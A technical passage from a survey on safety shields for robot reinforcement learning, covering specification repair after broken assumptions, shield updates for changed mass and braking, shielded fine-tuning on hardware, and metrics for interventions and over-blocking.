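Stopping is not always possible or safe. The robot 0.43 m from the wall cannot stop in time, a quadruped in mid-stride may fall if it freezes, and a car that halts on a motorway creates a new hazard. A fallback controller can handle some of these cases, such as by lowering the quadruped into a stable stance. However, the fallback fails if it depends on the assumption that has just broken. For example, emergency braking designed for a deceleration of 1.2 m/s² will not stop the robot within the planned distance if the floor allows less.

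The system can also relax the broken assumption and look for a new way to do the task. Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated this on a Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which had to carry a cup back and forth between two tables while avoiding other objects. Motion-capture cameras supplied all positions. A program synthesized from the specification chose the robot's actions, so there was no learned policy or separate shield, but the problem of replacing a strategy during a run is the same.

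When an assumption failed, the robot stopped its current action. The software then added the observed event to the assumption as an exception and made the current state the new starting state. If no strategy could complete the task under the relaxed assumption, the software searched for new skills, such as a route through a different area, and a motion planner turned them into movements. The researchers staged three violations in one run.

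| Violation | Relaxing the assumption | Finding new skills | Computing a new strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stone appeared where the robot meant to put a block | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s |
| The cup became empty on the way to the assembly table | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s |
| A cone moved into the robot's path | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s |

The robot recovered each time, but it could safely wait up to a minute and a half. The search for skills is partly random, and in another run the search for the empty cup took 38 s. Each exception covers only the exact combination of positions and action that the monitor has just observed, so the alarm goes off again if the cone moves between two other places.

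Meng and Kress-Gazit name two situations in which their method cannot recover. If an obstacle enters the aisle while the robot is in it, the current state already breaks the safety rule, and no new skill can change that. A new skill also does not help if the robot's low-level controller cannot carry it out reliably, for example because the robot is too uncertain of its own position.

### Repairing the specification automatically

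When no new skill can restore the guarantees, what remains is to weaken them. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, automate this for shields around learning agents. GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted form of linear temporal logic for which synthesis takes polynomial instead of doubly exponential time. A specification has the form

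$$\Big(\theta_e \wedge G\rho_e \wedge \bigwedge_i GF\,J^e_i\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\theta_s \wedge G\rho_s \wedge \bigwedge_j GF\,J^s_j\Big)$$

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains the guarantees. On each side, θ is a starting condition, ρ is a rule for every step, and $J$ is a condition that must hold again and again (F means "now or at some later step"). The shield allows any action that obeys the step rules and keeps the goals reachable, but it does not force the agent to pursue them.

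The researchers' first example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. Its two guarantees are

$$G(highwater \rightarrow X\,pump) \qquad\text{and}\qquad G(methane \rightarrow X\,\neg pump)$$

because running the pump in methane could cause an explosion. High water and methane together would demand that the pump be both on and off, so the specification assumes that they never coincide.

An environment checker compares every step with the assumptions. When high water and methane do coincide, the system pauses the agent and starts the repair:

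1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they permit the recorded run. Here it can simply drop the assumption that the two never coincide.
2. A synthesizer tests whether any strategy can still meet all the guarantees. If one can, it computes the new shield.
3. If none can, the synthesizer produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program weakens the guarantees so that this no longer counts as a failure, and it repeats the step as often as necessary.
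4. The synthesizer computes a shield from the weakened specification.

In the mine, the repair changes the first guarantee to "pump when the water is high and there is no methane". Weakening the methane rule would also have made the specification realizable, but Georgescu and colleagues changed the first guarantee because pumping in methane is more dangerous. They describe the repair as needing no human intervention, but the formulas do not contain that ranking of dangers, so an engineer has to supply it before deployment. The engineer also has to mark any rule that the repair may not change and provide a fallback for cases where no permitted repair exists. Without protected rules, the repair could remove every guarantee, which always makes the specification realizable but produces a shield that blocks nothing.

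Georgescu and colleagues also state that the new winning region always contains the current state. They derive this from two conditions, that the recorded run fits the weakened assumptions and that the new guarantees are no stricter than the old ones, but these are not sufficient. If the repair lowers the assumed braking rate to 1.1 m/s² and keeps the rule against touching the wall, the robot 0.43 m from the wall meets both conditions but is outside the new region. The synthesizer therefore has to check that the specification can be met from the current state, as Meng and Kress-Gazit do.

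No finite record can refute an assumption such as "methane eventually clears for two steps in a row", so the researchers propose warning the engineers after a long wait instead of repairing the specification. A single violation of any other assumption triggers a repair. Because a repair can only weaken the specification, one faulty methane reading at high water could permanently loosen the pumping rule.

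### A mine pump and a submarine

The experiments used a simulated mine and a modified version of the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The agents trained in an environment that met the assumptions and were then tested in one that broke them. In the game, oxygen fell by one unit per step during training, but in the tests the rate doubled once 48 units were left. The table gives test results from ten training runs for the mine and five for the game, with 20 test episodes per run.

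| Shield | Mine: episodes that met the repaired rules | Mine: average reward | Seaquest: episodes without running out of oxygen | Seaquest: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −672 | 0% | 0 |
| Original | 0% | −747 | 0% | 0 |
| Adaptive | 100% | −765 | 100% | 59 |
| Repaired before the test | not tested | not tested | 100% | 76 |

In the mine, the original shield allowed any action the agent chose whenever the two rules conflicted. This happened in only about 1% of steps, but that was enough to break the methane rule in every episode. The adaptive shield prevented these violations with almost no loss of reward. However, the success measure uses the repaired rules, so an episode can count as a success even if the pump is off while the water is high.

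The Seaquest agents stayed safe under the adaptive shield, but their average reward fell from 225 in training to 59. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that faster oxygen loss makes the game harder and that the agents may have memorised a route suited to the old rate. Given the spread between runs, the shield repaired before the test did about as well as the adaptive one. A designer who can foresee a change may therefore not need online repair.

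The timing of the change also made the handover easy. The researchers doubled the oxygen consumption when 48 units remained, so that the repair would not have to weaken any guarantee. A full tank holds 64 units, and the submarine initially uses one unit per step and moves 4 units of depth. It is therefore at most 64 deep when the change comes, and needs 32 units of oxygen to surface at the doubled rate. If the change had come with 30 units left, the submarine could have been at the maximum depth of 92, which is 23 steps from the surface. The original shield would have allowed this because surfacing would have used 23 units of oxygen at the original rate, but at the doubled rate it would use 46.

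The paper gives the length of training, 200,000 steps for the mine and up to 10 million for the game, but doesn't report how long repair or resynthesis took. Georgescu and colleagues warn that the exchange between the learning program and the synthesizer can become slow for large specifications or frequent repairs. This delay matters more in a real mine, where water keeps rising during the exchange, than in a simulator, which can be paused.

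*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) criticises the underlying repair algorithm for stopping at the first solution that works. Its example is an arbiter, a circuit that gives two devices access to a shared data bus. The original assumption is that the arbiter is never locked. After a run in which it was locked, the older algorithm dropped both this assumption and the rule that a locked arbiter must not grant access. Assuming only that the arbiter always becomes active again would have preserved every guarantee. The newer method searches for such alternatives and found repairs that preserved all guarantees in the paper's case studies. But one recorded lock provides no evidence that the arbiter will ever unlock, so a repair of this kind can preserve a guarantee by relying on an untested assumption.

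### Updating mass and braking force

The specification needs no repair when only a physical quantity changes and engineers know its new value, for example after fitting new brakes or loading a known weight. Stolz and colleagues studied this case with their simulated vehicle, a unicycle robot that can accelerate, brake and turn but not move sideways. The vehicle's barrier functions keep the distance to every obstacle at or above the braking distance at speed $v$, $m v^2/(2F_b)$, so the shield depends on the mass $m$ and the maximum braking force $F_b$.

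The policies trained with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, which gives the same deceleration of 2.0 m/s² as the first wall shield. The researchers then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the maximum braking and accelerating forces from 0.5 to 3.5. The robot needs four times the original braking distance with a braking force of 0.5, and 1.6 times the original distance with a mass of 1.6. They tested five policies for 100 episodes each at every setting, in four scenarios.

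With the old shield, collisions occurred mainly at low braking force and high mass, where the assumed braking distance was too short. In the second scenario, the shield received the new mass and forces while the policy stayed the same, which eliminated collisions at every setting. The updated shield intervened more often at low braking force because it allowed for longer braking distances. It restricted the policy less at high braking force, and the robot reached its goal more often.

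In the other two scenarios, Stolz and colleagues also changed the policy, either fine-tuning it for 200,000 steps under the updated shield or retraining it from scratch for two million. Both methods raised the reward and the goal-reaching rate when the robot could accelerate harder than before, but otherwise made little difference. Stolz and colleagues attribute this partly to the simplicity of the task.

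Their results are also a reason not to base retraining decisions on the intervention rate alone. Lower mass and stronger acceleration led to more interventions, but the reward and goal-reaching rate stayed about the same or improved.

The shield took the new values directly from the noise-free simulator and changed only between runs, so the experiment did not test detecting a broken assumption or replacing the shield while the robot is moving. A robot that picks up a crate of known weight could use the same procedure if it updates the shield before driving off. For worn brakes or a wet floor, the robot would first have to estimate the new braking force from its own operating data.

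## Fine-tuning a simulation-trained policy on the robot under a shield

An updated shield can keep a robot safe while the policy still outputs commands suited to the old brakes. The shield then has to intervene often, and the robot performs its task less well. More training can fix this, but it is slow on hardware. The 200,000 fine-tuning steps that Stolz and colleagues ran in simulation would take about 11 hours on a robot that receives five commands a second.

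At each step of training, the policy proposes a command, usually with random noise so that it tries new things. The shield approves or replaces the command, and the robot carries out the result. The learner then stores a transition (the starting state, an action, the reward and the next state) and updates the policy from stored transitions.

The shield may also keep control for more than one step. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) describes a method for legged robots in which a recovery policy returns control to the learner only when all the predicted future states are safe. The learner can therefore explore close to the safety limit, although the predictions come from an approximate model of the robot.

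### Which action to store

When the shield replaces a command, the learner can store either the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose a robot approaching a dock is at the last point where it can still stop, and it can either "brake" or "continue". Braking stops it at the dock and earns 1 point, while continuing would cause a crash and lose 10 points. The reward also deducts 0.1 points for abrupt commands, which here means whenever the stored action is "brake".

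The simulator's brakes were stronger than the robot's, so continuing for one more step was safe in simulation and saved time. The policy therefore starts on the robot with a learned value of 2 for "continue". On the robot, the shield replaces every "continue" with "brake".

| Stored after a replacement | Learned value of "continue" | Learned value of "brake" | Policy then proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
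| Proposed action, ordinary reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | continue |
| Executed action, ordinary reward | 2.0 | 0.9 | continue |
| Proposed action, reward minus a penalty of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | brake |

Storing the proposed action with the ordinary reward teaches the policy to rely on the shield. The shield stops the robot whenever the policy proposes "continue", so that proposal appears slightly better than choosing to stop, and without the shield the robot would crash every time. Storing the executed action doesn't help here either, because the robot never continues and no transition corrects the value of "continue" left over from simulation. Storing the executed action would do no harm if the simulator had already taught the policy that "continue" was worth less than 0.9.

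Some learning algorithms need a correction to train on actions the shield chose. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice for robots, is one of them because it computes its updates from the probability with which the policy chose the stored action.

### Penalties and earlier corrections

In the example, any penalty above 0.1 works, but a very large one can teach the policy never to dock. Suppose exploration noise makes the policy propose "continue" in 10% of approaches. With a penalty of 0.5, an approach is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 points on average. With a penalty of 20, it is worth 0.81 − 1.9 = −1.09, which is worse than staying away from the dock if staying away earns zero.

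In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) penalized an agent for using the shield in a simulated navigation task. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the agent used the shield. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent did everything it could to avoid the shield and lost much of its reward.

This shield works for robots that can always stop safely. Before each control step, it plans one more step of the policy's action followed by a complete stop, and computes the full regions that the robot and nearby obstacles could occupy during that plan. If these regions might overlap, the robot carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check. Each policy action lasts several control steps, so the robot may begin a movement and then brake abruptly partway through.

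Thumm and colleagues propose two methods that check the whole action before it begins. Proactive replacement draws random actions until one passes the check, and uses a neutral action such as standing still if none does. Proactive projection keeps the intended direction and looks for the farthest point on the straight path that the robot can reach without a collision.

A simulated six-joint arm trained to reach targets near a moving person, for a million steps with five random seeds. The basic shield triggered a failsafe stop in 2.5% of the policy's steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. Both methods cut this to about 0.25%, with little or no loss of reward. A third approach, which automatically adjusts the penalty to keep the number of stops below a limit, failed to learn a useful policy for the arm.

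The tenfold reduction is only in failsafe stops. Each proactive replacement or projection also overrides the policy, but earlier and more smoothly. The robot brakes abruptly less often, but this is not evidence that the policy has learned to propose safer actions. The trained agents also ran on a physical Schunk arm, without further training on it. A video shows the smoother movements, but no counts are given.

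### A backup policy and a simulated lab

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds a "Lab" stage between simulation and deployment, in a realistic but controlled setting such as a test track for cars. The robot has to reach a target indoors using colour camera images, without a map or depth sensor.

The method trains a performance policy to reach the target and a backup policy to avoid obstacles, using a safety value function of the kind described earlier. The shield evaluates the proposed action with this function and switches to the backup policy if the value is too low. Near misses also change the value, so the backup policy can learn without collisions.

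The first stage takes place in varied simulated rooms, where collisions do no damage. At first all actions come from the backup policy and the shield is off, because the value function is untrained and its estimates are unreliable. Gradually, more of the actions come from the performance policy and the shield is active more often.

The backup policy learns from the executed action, because it has to predict what that action leads to. The performance policy learns from the action it proposed, even when the shield blocks it, so that it associates the blocked proposal with what followed. This discourages unsafe proposals if the backup action earns less reward than a safe action would, which is usually true when the backup action is a detour around a chair. It would not discourage them at the dock, where the robot earns the full reward even when the shield brakes for it.

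In the Lab stage, both networks stay fixed. Before each run, the software draws a set of numbers that selects one of many behaviours, such as a particular way around the furniture. Fine-tuning takes place with the shield on and changes only the probability distribution of these numbers. Hsu and colleagues report 4 to 77% fewer safety violations during training than with earlier safe-learning methods, depending on the setting.

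Changing only a distribution makes it possible to apply a PAC-Bayes bound, a statistical guarantee for environments the robot has not encountered before. Let $P_0$ be the distribution before the Lab stage and $P$ the one after it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of $N$ Lab environments,

$$R_{\text{new}}(P) \ge R_{\text{Lab}}(P) - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

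Here $R$ is the average task score, which ranges from 0 to 1, and any run with a collision scores 0. KL measures how far fine-tuning has moved the distribution. With δ = 1%, even if fine-tuning leaves the distribution unchanged, the bound is 0.195 below the Lab score with 100 environments and 0.066 below it with 1,000.

Hsu and colleagues ran the Lab stage in simulation as well because it needed several hundred environments. Only the last stage used hardware, a quadruped that navigated ten real indoor spaces three times each with the shield on. The policy had finished training by then, so the shield protected a learning policy only in simulation.

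The bound guarantees a score of 70 to 90%, depending on the setting, in environments drawn from the same distribution as the Lab environments. Applying it to real rooms assumes that they come from that distribution too. Thirty runs can test this assumption only roughly, because even if all thirty succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

### Training on two real quadrupeds

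Two projects trained on the physical robot. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) combined a learning policy with a model-based controller that takes over near the safety limits. *SHOES* (Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka, 2026) adapted a walking policy to a robot wearing shoes, which change its grip, weight and leg length.

| | Real-DRL | SHOES |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Unitree A1 | Unitree Go2 with shoes |
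| Training on the robot | 20 episodes of 15 s (5 minutes) | 30,000 steps (10 minutes) |
| Safety violations | none reported with the controller on | robot never left its workspace |
| Falls | no count | no count |
| Interventions | no count of takeovers | no emergency intervention |
| Resets | no count | by hand after any fall |

In Real-DRL, the learning policy is called the "student" and a trusted controller the "teacher". A trigger checks whether the robot's state is within an inner region, a smaller copy of the safe set. When the robot reaches the edge, the teacher computes a control law from the robot's equations of motion and steers the robot back inside, where the student resumes control. This is a Simplex design, a standard arrangement in which a simple trusted controller backs up a complex one. It tests the current state instead of the proposed command, and it is not a shield computed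 from a safety game. The space between the inner region and the safety limits must be large enough to allow for computing time and motor lag.

The A1's safety rule limits body height to within 12 cm of the 24 cm target and forward speed to within 0.6 m/s of the commanded 0.35 m/s, but it doesn't limit tilt.

The learner stores the student's steps and the teacher's steps separately. The closer the robot is to the safety limits, the more teacher steps each training batch contains. In the paper's illustration, a batch of five contains no teacher steps when the robot is at the centre of the safe set and only teacher steps when it is near the edge. The learner therefore keeps training on dangerous situations, even though they are rare among thousands of uneventful steps.

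The learner stores only executed actions. In the published pseudocode, it also leaves out the student's last step before each takeover, so the student gets examples of good corrections but no record of the action that made them necessary. An overvalued action may then stay overvalued, as in the second row of the dock example.

A theorem states that the teacher keeps the robot within the limits and returns it to the inner region, provided that the model error stays below a bound. On a scale where the safety limit is 1, the teacher takes over at η and steers towards χη, and its controller is valid up to a distance θ from that target. The takeover point must lie within this distance:

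$$(1-\chi)\,\eta < \theta$$

For the A1, Mao and colleagues give χ = 0.3, θ = 0.3 and η = 0.6. With these values, the teacher would take control at a distance of 0.42 from its target, where its controller has no guarantee. Another passage gives η as 0.3, which avoids this problem but breaks a second condition, because the theorem then holds only for a model error up to about 0.0064 and the paper assumes 0.01. The case for safety on the A1 therefore depends on the experiment.

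In that experiment, policies trained in simulation with an earlier method did not keep the real robot safe, even though the training randomised delays and friction. Continuing their training on the robot without the teacher did not fix this. With the teacher, the robot stayed safe, and videos show it withstanding kicks, side pushes and a load of about 1.8 kg dropped on its back.

The teacher's computation needs fast hardware. For a simulated quadruped with 33 ms between control steps, it took 14 ms on a desktop computer and 36 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots.

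SHOES protects the robot by restricting the commands its policy receives. The policy's inputs include a commanded speed and direction, and random commands could send the robot into a wall. A component called SafeBox instead picks random points in a 3 by 2 metre rectangle and commands the robot to walk towards them, slowing as it gets close. A tracking camera supplies the robot's position.

SafeBox never checks or changes the joint commands, so it is not a shield in the sense used here. It cannot stop a fall, and a robot that stumbles near the edge may leave the rectangle. But the proposed and executed actions are always the same, which spares the learner from choosing between them.

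The learning method also provides some protection. The original network, with about 190,000 parameters, stays frozen, and training adjusts only about 5,600 additional ones. These have no effect at first, so the robot begins by walking exactly as it did before fine-tuning. Part of the correction they add has a fixed upper limit.

On the hardware, Tsuruhara and colleagues tested walking backwards at a commanded 0.30 m/s, the case with the largest loss in simulation. With shoes, the robot reached 0.10 m/s before fine-tuning and 0.25 m/s afterwards. The original policy reached only 0.15 m/s without shoes, so fine-tuning also corrected part of the mismatch between simulator and robot that existed before the shoes were added.

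In simulated tests with four other kinds of footwear, including skates, falls dropped from 55% to 6%. Training with such footwear on the real robot would be difficult because a person has to pick the robot up after every fall. The researchers suggest adding a policy for standing up again or a safety tether.

### Removing the shield after training

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an overly conservative shield can be used only temporarily. In simulated tasks with rare rewards and incomplete observations, the agents stayed safe after an initial period of shielded learning, so the researchers could eventually switch the shield off.

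This shows that dependence on a shield is avoidable, but the result comes from simulation, where violations after the shield is removed do no damage. A physical robot may also encounter conditions that never occurred during training. Suppose the wall robot has trained under the shield with the 0.417 m limit, on a floor that allows braking at 2.0 m/s². It needs only 0.25 m to stop from 1.0 m/s on that floor, so the shield seems far too cautious. If the shield is removed, further training might teach the policy to start braking 0.30 m from the wall. If the floor later allows only 1.4 m/s², the robot hits the wall at 0.4 m/s. The original shield would have prevented this because its margin covered floors the robot had never driven on.

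In a small hardware test for Real-DRL, Mao and colleagues switched the teacher off in episodes 1 and 20. They concluded from the robot's behaviour that the student had learned to be safe by episode 20. But one 15-second episode without a failure is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a per-episode failure rate of up to 95%.

An engineer can collect better evidence with the shield on, by counting how often it intervenes. If the robot approaches the wall 299 times without an intervention, the policy probably needs the shield in fewer than 1% of approaches under those conditions. The count may overstate the need, because the shield can also block safe actions. Narrowing the shield's margins using measurements from the robot is a safer way to recover lost performance than removing the shield.

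## How often transferred shields fail or block safe actions

Evaluating a transferred shield requires several metrics because the intervention rate alone does not show how often the shield blocks safe actions. Published trials also use similar names for different quantities, so their intervention rates may not be comparable.

### Measuring violations and interventions

Suppose a test has $N$ episodes and $M$ steps in total. At step $t$ the controller proposes the command $a_t$ and the robot carries out $u_t$. Each command has $n$ components, none larger than $u_{\max}$.

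| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Violations per episode | episodes with at least one violation / $N$ |
| Violations per step | steps with a violation / $M$ |
| Activation rate | steps in which the shield checks the command / $M$ |
| Intervention rate | steps with $u_t \ne a_t$ / $M$ |
| Size of the correction | $\frac{1}{u_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{Mn}\sum_t \lVert u_t-a_t\rVert^2}$ |
| Task loss | success rate without the shield − success rate with it |
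| Over-blocking rate | safe actions rejected / safe actions proposed |
| Unnecessary share of interventions | safe actions rejected / all actions rejected |

*SHIELD* (2025), which describes a safety filter for humanoid robots, and *SAGE* (2026) both measure violations per step in their simulated trials. In the simulated tasks of *SAGE*, adding a filter to an existing learning method reduced collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 steps per thousand. The share of episodes with a collision depends on how long each collision lasts. In episodes of 500 steps, the lower rate would affect about 61% of episodes if each collision lasted one step, but only about 9% if each lasted ten.

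Measured failure rates also depend on how a violation is defined. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tests a shield for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot commands. In its benchmark, the shield reduced the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes. If only episodes with a recorded contact between robot and hazard are counted, the shield reduced the rate from 53.9% to 13.2%. The shield therefore cut the rate by 58% under the broader definition and 76% under the narrower one.

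It also helps to record whether the policy or the shield was in control when a violation happened. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports on a shielded flight policy in 36 test worlds. With the revised shield, 20 missions succeeded and nine ended in a crash. Without a shield, seven succeeded. The shield was in control in seven of the nine crashes, so most of them came from its fallback manoeuvre and not from commands it had wrongly approved. Making this shield intervene earlier would not necessarily have helped. An earlier version had a rule that limited the aircraft when the system was uncertain. The rule was active for 18 seconds per mission and caused flights to time out.

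A shield that checks a command and approves it has activated but not intervened. Some shields also intervene without replacing any commands. The shield in *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) receives a sequence of commands and releases only those before the first predicted close approach to an obstacle. A count of replaced commands would miss the ones it withheld.

A low violation rate is of little use if the robot can no longer complete its tasks. The filter in *SAGE* lowered the success rate from 67.3% to 59.3%, though a different training method under the same filter raised it to 71.0%. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a shield reduced violations by discarding entire commands, and the robot completed none of its tasks.

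### Which blocked actions would have been safe

In a hypothetical log of 10,000 steps, the shield replaced 500 of the controller's proposed actions, 350 of which would have been safe. The intervention rate is 5%, and 70% of the interventions were unnecessary. If all 9,500 approved actions were safe, the controller proposed 9,850 safe actions and the shield blocked 350 of them, an over-blocking rate of 3.6%.

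The log alone is not enough to determine the figure of 350, because that figure depends on what would have happened if the robot had carried out the rejected action.

The engineer must also decide what the robot would have done next. Suppose the shield with the 0.417 m limit rejects "continue" at exactly that distance from the wall, on a floor that allows braking at 1.4 m/s². Continuing at 1.0 m/s for one more control step of 0.05 s would leave 0.367 m. Full braking needs 0.357 m, so the action would have been safe if the robot braked afterwards. If the robot had kept going at the same speed for half a second, it would have hit the wall. The shield would still be active at the next step, so the sensible assumption is that the fallback follows.

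One practical way to check whether a rejected action would have been safe is to load the logged state into a calibrated simulator, carry out the action followed by the fallback, and look for a violation. An engineer can label all 500 interventions this way with little effort. But the labels inherit the simulator's errors, and if the simulator uses the same wrong braking rate as the shield's model, it will reproduce the shield's mistakes. A more careful version labels an action safe only if the simulation shows no violation for any parameter value consistent with the measurements.

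In a physical test, the real robot carries out commands that the shield rejected, with protection such as a foam wall or a tether. The results reflect effects that no simulator models, but each test takes time, and the protection must not change the robot's motion. If engineers test a random 100 of the 500 interventions and find that 70 blocked safe commands, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unnecessary interventions is 60 to 79%.

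*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a test in which a person steered a robot arm holding an open bag of sweets. The filter blocked a sharp upward pull that would have spilled them, but only slowed a gentle side-to-side motion. The researchers also applied the filter to a policy that was already careful, and one sweet spilled in 15 runs. They take this as evidence that the filter is not too conservative, but the spill count alone can't establish that, because an arm frozen by the filter would not spill anything either.

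The remaining way to measure over-blocking is to compare the transferred shield with a reference shield that has the true model, and count the actions that the transferred shield rejects but the reference allows. The true model is available in simulation. For a physical robot, the best substitute is a model fitted to that robot on the same floor it runs on, so the comparison can measure the over-blocking caused by the extra margin but can't detect errors that both models share.

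In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) used simulator labels to measure over-blocking and also ran a reference filter. In their task, a planner steers a ball through a maze past a randomly placed block, using camera images and the ball's position and speed. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches the block or a wall during the action or the braking that follows. They used a log of random actions to set each filter's threshold so that the filter accepted about 2% of unsafe actions.

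| Information available to the filter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs with a contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | none | 72% | 48% |
| Planner's image features | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Planner's features, trained with safety labels | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate features trained only on safety labels | 19% | 72% | 7% |
| True position of the block | 26% | 74% | 3% |

The planner's image features contained almost no information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other, but a filter using these features never distinguished the two scenes. It could reject the unsafe actions only by rejecting safe ones too.

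The over-blocking rate predicted task loss poorly. The filter given the block's true position refused 26% of safe actions and the one given the planner's features refused 30%, yet the first reached almost twice as many goals. The rates were measured on random actions, whereas task loss depends on whether the filter refuses actions along the route the planner would otherwise take. The table also shows that the filter with the true position refused more safe actions than the one with separate features. This happened because it too was a trained classifier, so a reference shield should be computed from the true model, not learned.

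### FEARL: a small verified network

FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning) checks the policy before deployment, which reduces the number of steps that need a shield. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) divide the policy into two networks. A large controller condenses images and instructions into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module uses that list and simple sensor readings, such as laser distances, to choose the action. The module has only two layers of 32 units, so verification software can analyze it.

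The indoor robot measures 11 laser distances across its front half-circle and can turn left, turn right or drive forward. Five rules forbid actions when certain distances fall below 0.2 m. For example, an obstacle that close straight ahead rules out driving forward, and one on the left rules out both turning left and driving forward. The module has to obey these rules whatever the large controller sends it, even if an image is misread.

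A verifier divides all possible inputs into a certified region, in which the module obeys the rules, and an uncertified rest. The certificate is statistical. In the simulated tasks, the verifier aims for at most 0.5% of the certified region to be wrong, with 99.99% confidence. During operation, the shield lets certified inputs pass and checks the action only for the others. Corsi and colleagues prove that the activation rate α satisfies

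$$\alpha \le \bar d\;\mu(\text{uncertified})$$

Here μ is the share of all possible inputs that are uncertified, and $\bar d$ is the highest density with which the robot visits any input. If the robot visits all inputs equally often, $\bar d$ is 1, and with 21.1% of inputs uncertified, the shield would be active in at most 21.1% of steps. But laser readings in a real room cover a tiny part of the possible combinations. If some inputs came up five times as often as under equal visits, the bound would exceed 100% and be uninformative. The bound on violations also contains $\bar d$, which Corsi and colleagues don't report, so neither bound gives a usable number for their robots.

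The simulated tests covered a simple two-dimensional arena, indoor navigation with a wheeled Hello Robot Stretch 2, and outdoor navigation with a Unitree Go2 quadruped. The indoor test had two versions, one with a custom controller and one with SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action model.

| Simulated task | Certified inputs | Success: no shield | Success: shield | Violations: no shield | Violations: shield | Actions replaced |
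|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.74% |

Corsi and colleagues tested the policies for 100 episodes. At 95% confidence, a policy with no violations in 100 episodes could still have a true violation rate of up to 3.0%, which is higher than any of the rates without a shield. If they tested each of the three training seeds for 100 episodes, the limit falls to 1.0%.

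The SmolVLA version had more certified inputs than the custom one, but the shield replaced its actions about nine times as often and lowered its success rate by 12 percentage points. In the arena, the policy had no violations without the shield, yet the shield still replaced 0.09% of its actions. Those replacements were probably all unnecessary. The rule there forbids moving towards an edge from within 10% of it, and the policy evidently turned back in time on its own.

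### The Stretch trials

For the hardware trials, Corsi and colleagues used a policy that relied on a written instruction, the robot's tracked position and the laser distances, without an overhead image of the room. The policy drove the Stretch to marked goals in a 2.5 by 1.8 m area without retraining. Over 18 episodes with the shield, the robot had no collisions and succeeded in 61.1%. Without the shield, it collided in 27.8% of episodes and had the same success rate. The shield was active in 7.8% of steps.

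These percentages correspond to 11 successes in each condition and five collisions without the shield. If a collision ended the run, as in simulation, two unshielded runs ended with neither a success nor a collision, compared with seven shielded ones. The shield therefore seems to have replaced collisions with unfinished runs rather than successes. That is an improvement for a robot near people, but it means equal success rates don't show that the shield left the task undisturbed.

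With the formula for clean trials, no collisions in 18 episodes gives an upper limit of

$$1 - 0.05^{1/18} = 15.3\%$$

so the shielded robot could still collide in slightly more than one run in seven. The evidence that the shield helped is moderate. If it had no effect, a split as uneven as zero and five collisions would occur in about 5% of such experiments. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the safety guarantees are preserved on the hardware, which is more than 18 episodes can establish.

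It is tempting to compare the 7.8% with the 0.12% from the indoor simulation and conclude that the shield intervened 65 times as often on the real robot. The two figures differ in too many ways:

- The simulated figure counts replaced actions. The paper describes the hardware figure once as activation and once as intervention, so it may include checks that changed nothing.
- The hardware policy was a different one, without the overhead image.
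- Corsi and colleagues verified it with 100 sample points instead of 3,500 and with 97.6% instead of 99.99% confidence.
- The real area was about an eighth the size of the simulated one, so the robot was near a boundary more often.

The rules contain no model of the robot's motion. They work because the robot is slow. At the simulated top speed of 0.25 m/s, it covers about 6 cm per step and, braking at 1.2 m/s², stops in less than 3 cm. The same 0.2 m threshold would fail at 1.0 m/s. On the hardware, the software also averages the last three to five laser scans, which delays the readings by 0.1 to 0.2 s. It treats a missing reading as 3 m of free space, so it misses any object that reflects no laser light. If obstacles are within 0.2 m on both sides, the rules forbid all three actions, which is the kind of conflict that the realizability check by Kim and colleagues is meant to find.

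### Handovers from a human hand

The largest trial with people comes from Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*. A UR3e arm picked small objects such as screws from a person's palm, so the safety requirement limits the contact force to 50 N instead of forbidding contact. The policy learned in simulation, where its reward favoured gentle contact. On the robot, a shield limited the kinetic energy of the gripper:

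$$\tfrac12 m v^2 \le 0.30\ \text{J}$$

With the assumed mass of 0.93 kg, this caps the speed at 0.80 m/s. The shield scales down any faster command without changing its direction.

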